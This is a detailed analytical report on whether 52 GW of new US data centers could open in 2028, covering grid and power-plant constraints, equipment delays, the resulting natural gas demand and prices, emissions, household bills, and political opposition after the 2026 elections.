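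Operators therefore credit each plant only with the capacity it is likely to provide when supplies are short. On that basis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the grid to gain barely 15 GW a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade (*US Grid Constraints*, 2026). That capacity has to serve new factories and homes as well as data centers. The authors calculate that spare capacity across the country is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

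Goldman's discount for delays is based on years when many grids still had spare power, so the discount may need to be larger for the 2028 schedule. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year.

The existing electricity supply could support more data centers if they used less power during the few hours when supply is short. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think this could free tens of gigawatts, but doubt that many operators will agree to it soon.

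### Where the shortages would be

In May, Goldman Sachs compared planned power plants with planned data centers in each region. It found elevated reliability risks in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, where developers plan few power plants relative to expected demand. Those regions may have to turn some data centers away. Supplies in Texas and Georgia should tighten only slightly because both have many new plants on the way. Tennessee, New England and Florida are already so short of power that Goldman expected few new data centers there.

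Virginia and Texas, where more than a third of the 2028 additions would open, are on opposite sides of this divide. Virginia belongs to PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. Its July 2026 auction covered June 2028 to May 2029, most of the period in which the new data centers would open. PJM Interconnection's *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources* (2026) reports these results:

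- PJM fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years.
- The reserve margin will be 14.7%. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put PJM's target at about 20%.
- The price reached the legal maximum of $325 per megawatt per day, or about $119,000 a year for each megawatt.

The previous auction also fell short, by about 6,500 MW. PJM can still serve its customers despite a shortfall, but with thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts. The requirement already includes PJM's forecast of demand, so any data centers beyond that forecast would increase the shortfall.

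PJM thinks data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). It has asked federal regulators to approve a special auction for additional supply, but new gas plants from that auction would probably arrive too late for 2028. Developers also often abandon power plants after signing agreements to connect them to the grid. In PJM, they have abandoned about 24 GW of such projects since 2020, including 13.5 GW of gas plants.

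Texas has more planned generation but also more data centers seeking to connect. They accounted for over 87% of the connection requests that ERCOT was assessing in April, or roughly 357 GW, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. New speculative requests slowed after a state law required developers to prove control of their sites and pay at least $100,000 for a connection study. Goldman's milder view of Texas may still be too optimistic if much of the new supply is solar. In some congested areas, ERCOT's planners don't count solar farms when they calculate how much dependable power is available locally.

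### Turbines, transformers and workers

Gas plants provide the dependable power that data center operators want, but few will open in time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues checked construction sites in satellite images and expect less than 10 GW a year of new gas plants in 2026 and 2027. S&P Global expects a total of roughly 80 GW through 2030. If both forecasts are right, at least 60 GW would open between 2028 and 2030, an average of about 20 GW a year shared among all customers.

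US buyers ordered 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025, the most since 2000, and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026. Most of these turbines will arrive too late to power data centers that open in 2028. Worldwide orders rose 72% to about 103 GW in 2025, and some large turbines now take more than five years to arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) reports that waits can reach eight years and that some data center builders are buying refurbished jet engines instead.

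GE Vernova, one of the three companies that dominate the gas turbine market, is already selling production slots for 2030 through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. It plans to make 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030, but shipments will not increase much until 2028 and 2029. One customer, SoftBank, has ordered nearly 8 GW for a single site in Ohio.

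Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months to deliver. A developer who ordered one on the day of the November note would receive it between May 2028 and November 2029, and would then have to install it.

Even a site with enough generation nearby needs transformers and high-voltage switches to connect to the grid. The transformers that link power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a customer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because equipment is unavailable. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay, and the developer can be left with a finished building and no power to run it.

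There is less evidence about worker shortages. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) lists them among the problems facing several billion-dollar projects, and Goldman's strategists name skilled labor as a possible limit. Turbine makers also lack workers for precision casting and repairs. None of these sources estimates how many electricians or engineers 52 GW would require. If the number of buildings nearly doubled and each became larger, demand for electrical workers would probably more than double in two years, which is less time than most apprentices need to train.

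### Power plants at the data center

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. They also expect total US additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. A constant growth rate between those two figures would give 42 GW in 2028, and equal yearly increases would give 52.5 GW. Few other forecasts come this close to Goldman's.

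On-site generation is growing because developers have found alternatives to large turbines. Fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it, and large piston engines are quicker to obtain and install. Some AI companies also now accept lower reliability. Operators traditionally aimed to keep data centers running 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Meta aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centers, which allows up to 3.7 days of downtime a year, and these have no backup generators. A single on-site plant can meet the lower standard much more cheaply.

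Texas lets developers combine grid power with their own generation. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a 1,000 MW data center could connect to a line with room for only 100 MW if it generated the rest itself. Other developers are putting data centers next to existing power plants. Reported projects of this kind in Texas total about 2.9 GW, but they use electricity that would otherwise go to the public grid. The largest, a 1.2 GW Amazon site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, will not reach full power until 2032.

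Developers have announced many projects. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of on-site gas plants, though only 56% of that capacity has a target date. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs expects 52 GW of US data centers in 2028* gives a higher figure, 189 GW, for gas plants in development with a direct link to data centers, nearly twice as much as six months earlier. Very little of this capacity is running; Cleanview counted 2 GW.

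Another risk is that a data center that generates its own power may depend on a new gas pipeline instead of the electricity grid, as Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico does. Its developers first planned to use gas turbines and listed two models "depending on availability for purchase". In April 2026 they switched to fuel cells, which pollute less. The fuel cells still needed the pipeline, but the pipeline company could not get permission for its route. Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect 2029.

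### Can money buy time?

The economics support the Goldman analysts' view that heavy spending could speed up construction. Gas generation now costs roughly $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 billion for 1 GW, compared with $47 billion for the data center. A gigawatt of computing rents for $10–15 billion a year. We calculate that a developer could pay twice the normal price for power equipment and recover the extra cost by opening about three months earlier.

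This is a good reason to expect builders to find power that a utility would consider too expensive. Patel described people who buy turbines just to resell them, and SemiAnalysis has seen many more turbines come up for resale.

But a developer that pays more mostly just moves ahead of another developer. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, yet buyers are still booking production slots into the 2030s. The company will have installed about 80% of the machinery for its expansion by the end of 2027, and new machines take another six to 12 months to reach planned output. Much of the additional supply will therefore arrive in late 2028 or later.

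Electricity looks like the tightest limit for 2028. If the grid can supply 10 to 15 GW of new data center demand, it can support about 14 to 21 GW of capacity at 70% utilization. On-site plants would have to power the other 31 to 38 GW, or 59% to 73% of the forecast 52 GW. If on-site plants powered only half of the new capacity, we estimate that 29 to 43 GW could open in 2028.

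## What 52 GW would mean for gas demand and prices

Most power plants at data centers burn natural gas, and so do many of the plants that grid operators turn up when demand rises. We estimate that 52 GW of new data centers would raise US gas demand by about 3.5 billion cubic feet per day (Bcf/d), or about 3% of US production, once all of them had run for a full year. Goldman Sachs's gas outlook already includes more than half of that increase, which leaves about 1.6 Bcf/d of demand beyond the outlook.

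Producers drill more wells only if the price covers their costs, so extra demand can raise the price for every gas customer. The US benchmark is the price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. Traders quote it in dollars per million British thermal units (MMBtu), a unit of heat. A thousand cubic feet of gas contains slightly more than 1 MMBtu.

### What Goldman forecast for prices

Goldman's gas outlook assumes an average of 28 GW of new data center capacity a year for 2027–2035, according to Head Topics. The 52 GW forecast for 2028 is 24 GW above that average, though the outlook may assume more or less than 28 GW for 2028 itself. For 2027, Goldman's October forecast implies 26 GW, slightly below the average. Over the two years, developers would add 22 GW more than the average rate implies.

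According to The Business Times, the analysts said only that faster growth supports the high Henry Hub prices they already expected for 2028–2030. Neither outlet gives a price or mentions a change to the forecast.

Goldman's latest public gas price forecasts for 2028 and 2029 appear to be from December 2025, and they were low. Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs says it maintains its USD 4.50/MMBtu summer 2026 NYMEX gas* (2025) gives $2.70 per MMBtu for 2028 and $2.75 for 2029. Ten days later, Struyven, Dart and colleagues (2025) forecast $4.60 for 2026 and $3.80 for 2027 in *2026 Outlook*, and expected prices to fall sharply after that.

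Their reasoning depended on exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. They expected new LNG plants to produce more than the world could use. European storage would fill in 2028 and 2029, and prices there would drop until shipping American gas lost money. Exporters would then cancel cargoes, leaving more gas in the United States and lowering the Henry Hub price.

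Goldman's view of those years therefore reversed within the following eleven months. Data centers may have contributed, but war in the Persian Gulf is the more obvious cause. Stockman's *Pay Baby Pay*, a report for the campaign group Oil Change International, notes that a bombing in March 2026 damaged the world's largest LNG plant, in Qatar, and that repairs will take years. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) also found that damage to the region's LNG plants had changed the medium-term outlook.

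The expected gas glut now seems likely to come later. In September, Goldman forecast that European gas would average only €19 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2030–35 as new American and Qatari supply arrived, according to Business Today's *European gas prices may stay elevated this winter as LNG disruptions persist* (2026). The high Henry Hub prices that Goldman expects would then end about when the glut begins.

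### Converting gigawatts into gas

Our estimate uses Goldman's 70% utilization rate. It also assumes that gas plants supply 60% of the electricity and burn 7 MMBtu per MWh, roughly what a modern combined-cycle plant needs. Combined-cycle plants use the exhaust heat from one turbine to drive another.

- 52 GW of capacity × 70% = 36.4 GW of power demand
- 36.4 GW × 60% from gas = 21.8 GW
- 21.8 GW × 24 hours = about 524,000 MWh a day
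- 524,000 MWh × 7 MMBtu = about 3.7 million MMBtu a day, or 3.5 Bcf/d

The same calculation for the 24 GW above Goldman's assumption gives 1.6 Bcf/d.

The 60% share comes from an earlier Goldman forecast, *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge* (Davenport, Singer and colleagues, April 2024), which assumed that gas would meet 60% of the new demand and renewables 40%. It projected that all the growth in US data centers through 2030 would add about 3.3 Bcf/d of gas demand. At the same gas share, the data centers opening in 2028 alone would now add slightly more than that.

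The 2024 forecast also suggests that 7 MMBtu per MWh may be too low. Davenport and colleagues expected data centers to use about 250 TWh more electricity by 2030 than in 2023. If gas supplied 60% of that, 3.3 Bcf/d works out to a little over 8 MMBtu per MWh. At that rate, 52 GW would need about 4.2 Bcf/d. The rate is probably higher because they expected about a third of the gas-fired power to come from peaking plants, which run only when demand is high and burn more fuel per MWh.

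The table shows how the result changes with the gas share and the type of plant. We use 9 MMBtu per MWh for engines and simple turbines.

| Share of electricity from gas | At 7 MMBtu per MWh | At 9 MMBtu per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 Bcf/d | 3.0 Bcf/d |
| 60% | 3.5 Bcf/d | 4.5 Bcf/d |
| 80% | 4.7 Bcf/d | 6.1 Bcf/d |
| 100% | 5.9 Bcf/d | 7.6 Bcf/d |

Gas plants generate 40% of US electricity today, but they would probably supply a larger share of the new demand. Nuclear plants, wind farms and solar farms already run whenever they can, so gas and coal plants usually meet an unexpected increase in demand.

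On-site generation would raise the gas share further. Grid limits could force developers to supply 59% to 73% of the new capacity from their own plants. Many of these plants would be inefficient. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) reports that engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the gas plants proposed for data centers.

If on-site engines and turbines powered 60% of the 52 GW and the grid supplied the rest, with gas generating 40% of grid power as it does today, gas demand would rise by about 5.5 Bcf/d. That is more than 1.5 times our main estimate. Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants would reduce the increase. Slow installation of computers would also reduce it. At 50% utilization, our main estimate falls to 2.5 Bcf/d.

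Much of the effect would come after 2028. If the data centers opened at an even pace during the year, gas demand for 2028 would rise by about 1.8 Bcf/d, half of the full 3.5 Bcf/d. If they all opened between July and December, the increase would be about 0.9 Bcf/d. The full increase would arrive in 2029, or later if operators took time to fill the buildings.

### Can producers keep up?

US producers have recently increased output by more than this in a single year. *US natgas output to hit record high in 2026, while demand declines* (DiSavino, 2026) puts US output of dry gas, the kind that pipelines deliver to customers, at 107.4 Bcf/d in 2025. Gulf News' *US on track for record natural gas production in 2026* reports that the EIA expected marketed production, a broader measure, to rise by 4 Bcf/d to 122.5 Bcf/d in 2026.

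Some of this growth depends on the gas price and some on the oil price. The gas price matters in the Haynesville field of Louisiana and East Texas, where companies drill for gas rather than oil. Menon (2026), in *Goldman Sachs says US natural gas output shows signs of price sensitivity*, reported that production there fell by 0.2 Bcf/d between December 2025 and May 2026, when Henry Hub prices were below $3 for most of the spring. But companies had added many drilling rigs in the first quarter, which would let them open more wells by the end of the year.

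In the Permian field of Texas and New Mexico, gas comes up with the oil. Companies drill there when oil is expensive, even if gas is cheap, and the war has raised oil prices. The EIA put the average price of Brent crude, the global benchmark, at $114 a barrel in September. New pipelines from the Permian, with 4.5 Bcf/d of capacity, were due to open in the second half of 2026. They could carry more gas than would be burned to power all 52 GW of data centers in our main estimate, though other customers will want the gas too.

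Citi's *Data Centers Driving U.S. Gas* (2024) estimates the cost of the most expensive gas that producers would need to supply in 2030, which gives a rough idea of how much prices might have to rise. That cost would rise from about $2.75 per thousand cubic feet to $3.25 if demand grew by 10–14 Bcf/d, and to $3.75 if demand grew by 20 Bcf/d.

The last 6–10 Bcf/d of demand therefore added 50 cents to the price, or 5–8 cents per Bcf/d. At that rate, the 1.6 Bcf/d above Goldman's assumption would add 8–14 cents, and the full 3.5 Bcf/d would add 18–30 cents. This is a long-run estimate from 2024. Prices could rise much more for a few months if demand grew faster than companies could drill wells and lay pipelines.

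Two later analyses suggest that each additional Bcf/d will become more expensive. Using data from Rystad Energy, Stockman found that production can keep growing after 2030 only at prices above $4 per thousand cubic feet. Cheaper fields can't meet all the new demand, so the Haynesville, where wells are deeper and more expensive, would provide nearly two-thirds of net growth by 2035. Wood Mackenzie's *Defying gravity* (2026) forecasts that the Henry Hub price will approach $5 by 2035, adjusted for inflation. Its annual average has mostly stayed between $2 and $4 for the past decade.

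Both forecasts depend on demand growing for many years. One year of 52 GW would move the market only slightly closer to the forecast prices. Three years at 52 GW would add about 4.9 Bcf/d more gas demand than three years at 28 GW. At Citi's rates, that difference would raise gas prices by 25–41 cents.

Wood Mackenzie calls its own forecast of a steep price rise a "contested position" in Rigzone's *Decade of Cheap Henry Hub Gas Coming to End, WoodMac Warns*. The firm has lowered its 2050 price forecast by nearly $1, to $6.50, because it expects more supply from the southern United States.

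Henry Hub is also a local price, and a shortage of pipelines can make gas much more expensive elsewhere. Davenport and colleagues found that a new pipeline takes about four years from announcement to opening. Texas data centers are close to the Permian, but a campus far from spare pipeline capacity might have to wait for a pipeline or pay more for gas.

### Recent price forecasts

The gas market in late 2026 shows no sign of a shortage. Inventories were expected to reach 3,985 billion cubic feet by the start of winter, the most since 2016, according to BIC Magazine's *EIA expects highest natural gas inventories in a decade heading into winter* (2026).

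In January, the EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) forecast an average gas price of just under $4.60 for 2027. By November, the agency had cut that forecast to $2.88, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026).

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, December 2025 | $4.60 | $3.80 | $2.70 | $2.75 |
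| EIA, January 2026 | just under $3.50 | just under $4.60 | – | – |
| EIA, March 2026 | $3.76 | $3.85 | – | – |
| EIA, October 2026 | $3.48 | $3.16 | – | – |
| EIA, November 2026 | – | $2.88 | – | – |

All prices are per MMBtu. The March figures come from Rigzone's *EIA Sees NatGas 'Relatively Unaffected' by Hormuz Development* (2026), which attributes that month's cut to mild weather and higher production.

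The EIA's forecast of the 2027 gas price fell by about $1.70 in ten months, more than five times the long-run effect we estimated for all 52 GW. Data center construction was accelerating over the same period, so other forces had more influence on the price.

Goldman's forecasts for 2026 were also too high. In January, just after a cold spell had driven gas futures up by 119% in five days, the bank expected a summer price of $3.75/mmBtu (John, 2026, *US summer gas prices to keep above $3.50/mmBtu, Goldman Sachs says*). By August, the EIA expected the third quarter to average $2.87.

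The EIA's monthly forecasts stop at 2027, so none of this disproves Goldman's view of 2028–2030. The agency also assumes less data center growth than Goldman does. In August it cut its forecast for growth in Texas electricity demand in 2027 from 14% to 6%, after the governor paused new data center projects. If gas stays below $3 through 2027, companies will drill fewer wells and have less gas ready to sell in 2028, which could raise prices.

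### Exports could matter more than data centers

LNG plants will probably add far more to US gas demand than one year's new data centers. S&P Global's *Data centers to lift US gas demand but LNG looms larger* (2025) reports a forecast that gas deliveries to these plants will rise by more than 18 Bcf/d between 2024 and 2030. That is five times the gas demand from the 52 GW in our main estimate. The EIA expects LNG exports to grow from 15 Bcf/d in 2025 to 19 Bcf/d in 2027.

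Other forecasters also expected data centers to be the smaller source of growth this decade. In September 2025, Jack Weixel of East Daley Analytics predicted that US gas demand would grow by 25 Bcf/d by 2030, including 5 Bcf/d from AI data centers (Argus Media, *US gas demand may grow 25 Bcf/d by 2030*, 2025). An analyst at the oil company ConocoPhillips put the amount from AI at 4–8 Bcf/d.

More recently, Wood Mackenzie forecast that power plants' gas demand would rise by just over 4 Bcf/d within five years, and possibly by more. It also expected power generation to overtake LNG as the main source of growth in gas demand. If Goldman's forecast for 2028 is right, the data centers added that year would account for most of the 4 Bcf/d.

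Exports also limit how far US prices can rise. Exporters typically pay 115% of the Henry Hub price for their gas, plus the cost of shipping it and turning it back from liquid to gas. When that total exceeds the price overseas, they can cancel cargoes, and American customers can use the gas instead.

At the exchange rate in Goldman's December outlook, €19 per MWh is about $6.50 per MMBtu. If Henry Hub reached $5, an exporter would pay $5.75 for the gas and have only about 75 cents left for everything else. If LNG is plentiful, many exporters would probably stop shipping to Europe at Henry Hub prices much above $5. One energy analyst quoted by S&P Global thought spikes to $8 or $9 were possible in an emergency but would quickly reduce LNG shipments.

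The case for high US gas prices is stronger while the Persian Gulf is exporting less LNG than usual. European and Asian buyers then pay enough to keep American export plants running at full capacity, so data centers and exporters compete for the same gas. The case is strongest if the Gulf's exports recover slowly and new US export plants open on time.

### Solar, batteries and coal

Renewable power is growing fast enough to meet most of the increase in demand the EIA expects, but 52 GW of data centers would need far more electricity. The agency forecasts that solar will rise from 7% of US generation in 2025 to 9% in 2027, and wind from 11% to 12%. From these rounded shares, we estimate that their combined annual output will grow by about 160 TWh over the two years. Total US electricity use should rise by about 154 TWh in the same period. The EIA expects the gas share of generation to fall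 from 40% to 39%.

The 2028 data centers would use 319 TWh in a full year, twice what solar and wind are adding in two years. Davenport and colleagues assume that solar farms produce about 27% of their maximum output on average, so supplying 319 TWh a year would take about 135 GW of new solar farms. Batteries can shift some of that power to the evening but help less during several cloudy days in a row.

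Coal limits gas prices more immediately. Many utilities own both coal and gas plants, or buy from both, and they use more coal when gas becomes expensive. The EIA expects coal's share of generation to fall from 17% in 2025 to 15% in 2027, partly because gas is cheap. Higher gas prices would slow or reverse that decline, as long as the coal plants stay open. Struyven and colleagues expected coal plant retirements to keep tightening power supplies.

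### The 189 GW of planned gas plants

Several reports on the November note mention 189 GW of gas-fired capacity planned for data centers. This figure comes from Global Energy Monitor's August 2026 analysis by Martos, not from Goldman's forecast. Global Energy Monitor is a nonprofit that tracks energy projects. The energy site OilPrice combined the figure with the Goldman story in an article, and UA.News took it from there.

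Developers were building only 16.9 GW of the 189 GW, or about 9%. More than half of the projects for data centers had no named supplier for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter had no start year. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) quoted Martos as saying it was "nearly impossible nowadays to guess" which proposals were realistic.

Around 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically started operating, according to an estimate by Cleanview founder Michael Thomas in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would be built, though not necessarily by 2028. The rate may be too high for a list that nearly doubled in six months. S&P Global counted 156.9 GW of planned fossil-fuel plants for all US customers in the second quarter of 2026, less than half of Global Energy Monitor's total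 of 378 GW.

If all 189 GW of plants on the list were built, ran at 60% of full output and needed 8 MMBtu of gas per MWh, we calculate that they would burn about 21 Bcf/d, a fifth of current US production.

The 16.9 GW of on-site plants under construction in mid-2026 is a better guide to 2028, and it looks too small. If on-site plants had to supply 31 to 38 GW of the new data centers, those centers would draw 22 to 27 GW at 70% utilization. The plants under construction could not meet that demand even at full output with no spare machines, so developers would have to build many more by the end of 2028.

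### Emissions and household bills

By our calculation, burning 3.5 Bcf/d of gas would release about 71 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, using a standard 53 kilograms per MMBtu. That is about 1.4% of the 4.9 billion tons the US emitted from fossil fuels in 2025. The 1.6 Bcf/d above Goldman's assumption would account for about 33 million tons. If developers relied heavily on inefficient on-site plants, the total could reach 110 million tons.

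These figures leave out methane leaks and any extra coal use. A coal plant releases roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, so supplying a tenth of the data centers' electricity from coal would add 32 million tons. In 2025, Goldman expected the growth of data centers worldwide to add 215–220 million tons through 2030, according to RCR Wireless. The gas burned for US data centers opening in 2028 would produce about a third of that each year.

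The 52 GW would raise household bills only slightly through fuel prices unless gas became scarce. If Henry Hub rose by $1 and suppliers passed on the full increase, a home that uses 60,000 cubic feet of gas and 10,000 kWh of electricity a year would pay about $62 more for gas. It would also pay up to $70 more for electricity, assuming that gas plants set the power price at all hours. Based on our estimate from Citi's figures, the full 52 GW would cost this household roughly $24–40 a year, of which $11–18 would come from the capacity above Goldman's assumption.

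A shortage of power plants could raise electricity bills more than gas prices do. The EIA expects wholesale electricity in PJM to cost 41% more in 2026 than in 2025, even though it expects the Henry Hub gas price to average slightly less.

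## Local opposition and the 2026 elections

Goldman Sachs's analysts said policy changes after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 could reduce the growth they forecast. Democrats who had promised to pause data center construction won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio that day, and voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The direct reduction in the 2028 forecast will probably be a few gigawatts, because most restrictions apply only to projects that still need approval. Long pauses in several states could lower the forecast much more, since developers have not started about half of the capacity due in 2028.

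### What the polls measured

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026, a third of Americans approved of the pace of data center construction. Only 14% would support a data center in their own community for the AI projects of companies such as Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. CNA's report on the poll gives no sample size and only paraphrases the questions. If the pollsters named the companies, some answers may reflect opinions of Musk or Meta as much as of the data center. The other 86% may include people who were unsure as well as opponents.

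Other surveys found similar opposition. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* describes a summer poll in which opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. An August survey published by the news site Heatmap put opposition at 75%, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Exit polls put it at 76%, according to Sunnucks's *Blue blowout*.

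It is less clear how many votes the issue decided. In the exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that data centers were not among most voters' top issues. These findings are compatible, since a voter can call data centers important when asked about them and still care more about grocery prices.

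Public hostility had not slowed construction by mid-2026. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield found that US data center capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026).

### The votes of 3 November

The nonpartisan research group Ballotpedia counted 41 local data center measures in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. The consultancy Redbud counted 44, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives final results for the 41. Voters backed limits everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

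Many of the measures will block little or nothing. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) lists seven advisory questions in Illinois and one in New Jersey, and the Maine measures it lists were temporary pauses. The strictest of the common types, found especially in Ohio, bans data centers that use more than 25 MW, which would rule out the average 49 MW building in Goldman's forecast.

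In Sunbury, Ohio, one such ban threatens a $2 billion Amazon project. At Foxconn's prices, $2 billion would pay for about 43 MW of capacity including computers, or about 130 MW of building and plant alone. Rystad Energy estimates that Ohio's local bans could together block about 1 GW, though it is unclear whether they apply to projects that already have approval, which state law often protects.

The state elections matter more because governors can affect many projects. Democrats took five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Nevada and Iowa. Gina Hinojosa in Texas promised to pause approvals until legislators adopt new protections, and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia said she would order a pause immediately. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans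 or moratoriums, according to the Associated Press.

Some Republicans also wanted pauses. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor whom Hinojosa defeated, had already imposed one, and Vivek Ramaswamy called for a temporary halt to approvals while running for governor of Ohio.

### Where the 45% figure comes from

In an analysis of the elections, Goldman said that states where Democrats were likely to add restrictions held roughly 45% of planned US data center capacity, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). Texas alone held about 25%. CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* has the 45% figure in its headline but never explains it.

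The 45% therefore measures where projects are, and Goldman did not predict that the country would lose them. The bank expected short-lived halts, according to Li and Li in *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents*. In the same analysis, reported by newmoney, Goldman expected the issue to become somewhat less important.

Other analysts published similar shares, which differ mainly in the states they include. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) and The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) both used Cleanview's tracker. *Data center diaspora* (Sunnucks) gives a figure from the data firm Modo Energy.

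| Source | Share of planned US capacity | States included |
|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | 77% | All states that will have a Democratic governor |
| Goldman Sachs, from Freedom Bunker | about 45% | States where Democrats are likely to add restrictions |
| Thomas | 41% | States where newly elected governors could pause projects |
| The National | 37% | The five states where Democrats replaced Republicans |
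| Modo Energy, from Sunnucks | 26% | States whose new governor plans an immediate halt |

All five shares include projects that may never be built. They can also include already permitted buildings, which a pause on new approvals would not stop.

### Who can stop or delay a data center

Local governments control zoning, the rules on what owners may build on their land. The investment firm Interconnected Capital counted 372 moratoriums and 43 permanent bans on data centers across the country, according to Sunnucks. These counts are a poor measure of lost capacity, since a town can ban data centers that nobody planned to build there.

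States issue most of the air and water permits, so a governor can delay even a project with local support. In July, New York's governor paused permits for new hyperscale data centers. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centers of 20 MW or more, but the governor vetoed it.

State utility commissions decide what data centers pay for electricity and what they must promise before a utility reserves power for them. From January, new contracts in Virginia will require a 14-year commitment and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a 49 MW building, the maximum collateral is about $74 million, or 3% of the $2.3 billion the building and its computers would cost at Foxconn's prices. A hyperscaler can easily afford the collateral, but a developer without a customer would find the 14-year commitment much harder to accept.

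Rystad Energy expects such contracts to have a more lasting effect than the pauses. States with more than half of planned capacity already have similar rules. These rules should still reduce the 2028 forecast only slightly, because they mainly remove speculative projects, and Goldman's discount should already exclude many of those.

Texas also controls most of its own grid. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires large customers to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests within the state and accept disconnection in an emergency. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that ERCOT's list of large connection requests has nevertheless reached 474 GW. States in the PJM region have less direct control. In January, 13 governors and two members of President Trump's cabinet urged PJM to propose new data center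 rules to federal regulators, according to S&P Global.

Legislatures can also reduce tax breaks. The Center on Global Energy Policy reports that Iowa limited its sales tax exemptions to 10 or 15 years. Florida raised the minimum size for an exemption from 15 MW to 100 MW, which favors the large campuses that opponents dislike most. Losing a tax break makes a data center more expensive but does not stop a developer from building it.

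The federal government controls permits for projects on federal land and for interstate pipelines. An executive order from July 2025 speeds up federal reviews for projects that cost more than $500 million or add more than 100 MW of demand. Democrats will control Congress, but Trump can veto any national moratorium.

### Project Jupiter and other stalled projects

The best-known count of data center projects blocked or delayed by local opposition comes from Data Center Watch and ends in June 2025. It found that opponents blocked six projects and delayed ten between May 2024 and March 2025, worth $64 billion in all. Between March and June 2025, they blocked another eight and delayed nine, worth $98 billion, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

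These totals are hard to convert into gigawatts. At $35–48 billion per gigawatt, the $162 billion would represent about 3 to 5 GW, or 11 to 16 GW if developers had quoted only the cost of buildings and plant. More than half of the projects were delayed rather than cancelled. One was a $17 billion development in the Atlanta suburbs, which went on hold in May 2025 after the county stopped data center development for 180 days.

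The count also relies on news reports, court filings and social media, so more press coverage could have raised it. Construction was growing quickly, which gave opponents more projects to fight. Because these delays happened in 2024 and 2025, Goldman's historical on-time rates should already reflect some of them.

In March 2026, New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter cross state land. The project is a $165 billion campus in New Mexico for OpenAI, and its fuel cells would supply 2.45 GW using gas from the new pipeline. The proposed route is about 17 miles long, and only 0.63 miles of it crosses state land, according to Source New Mexico's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026).

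In May the federal Bureau of Land Management used emergency powers to approve 16 miles of the pipeline route after a 14-day review, a process that normally takes a year (Source New Mexico's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026)). But the bureau had no power over state land, and Garcia Richard refused again in July. She wrote that the pipeline would benefit investors without significantly benefiting state lands (Bowling's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026)).

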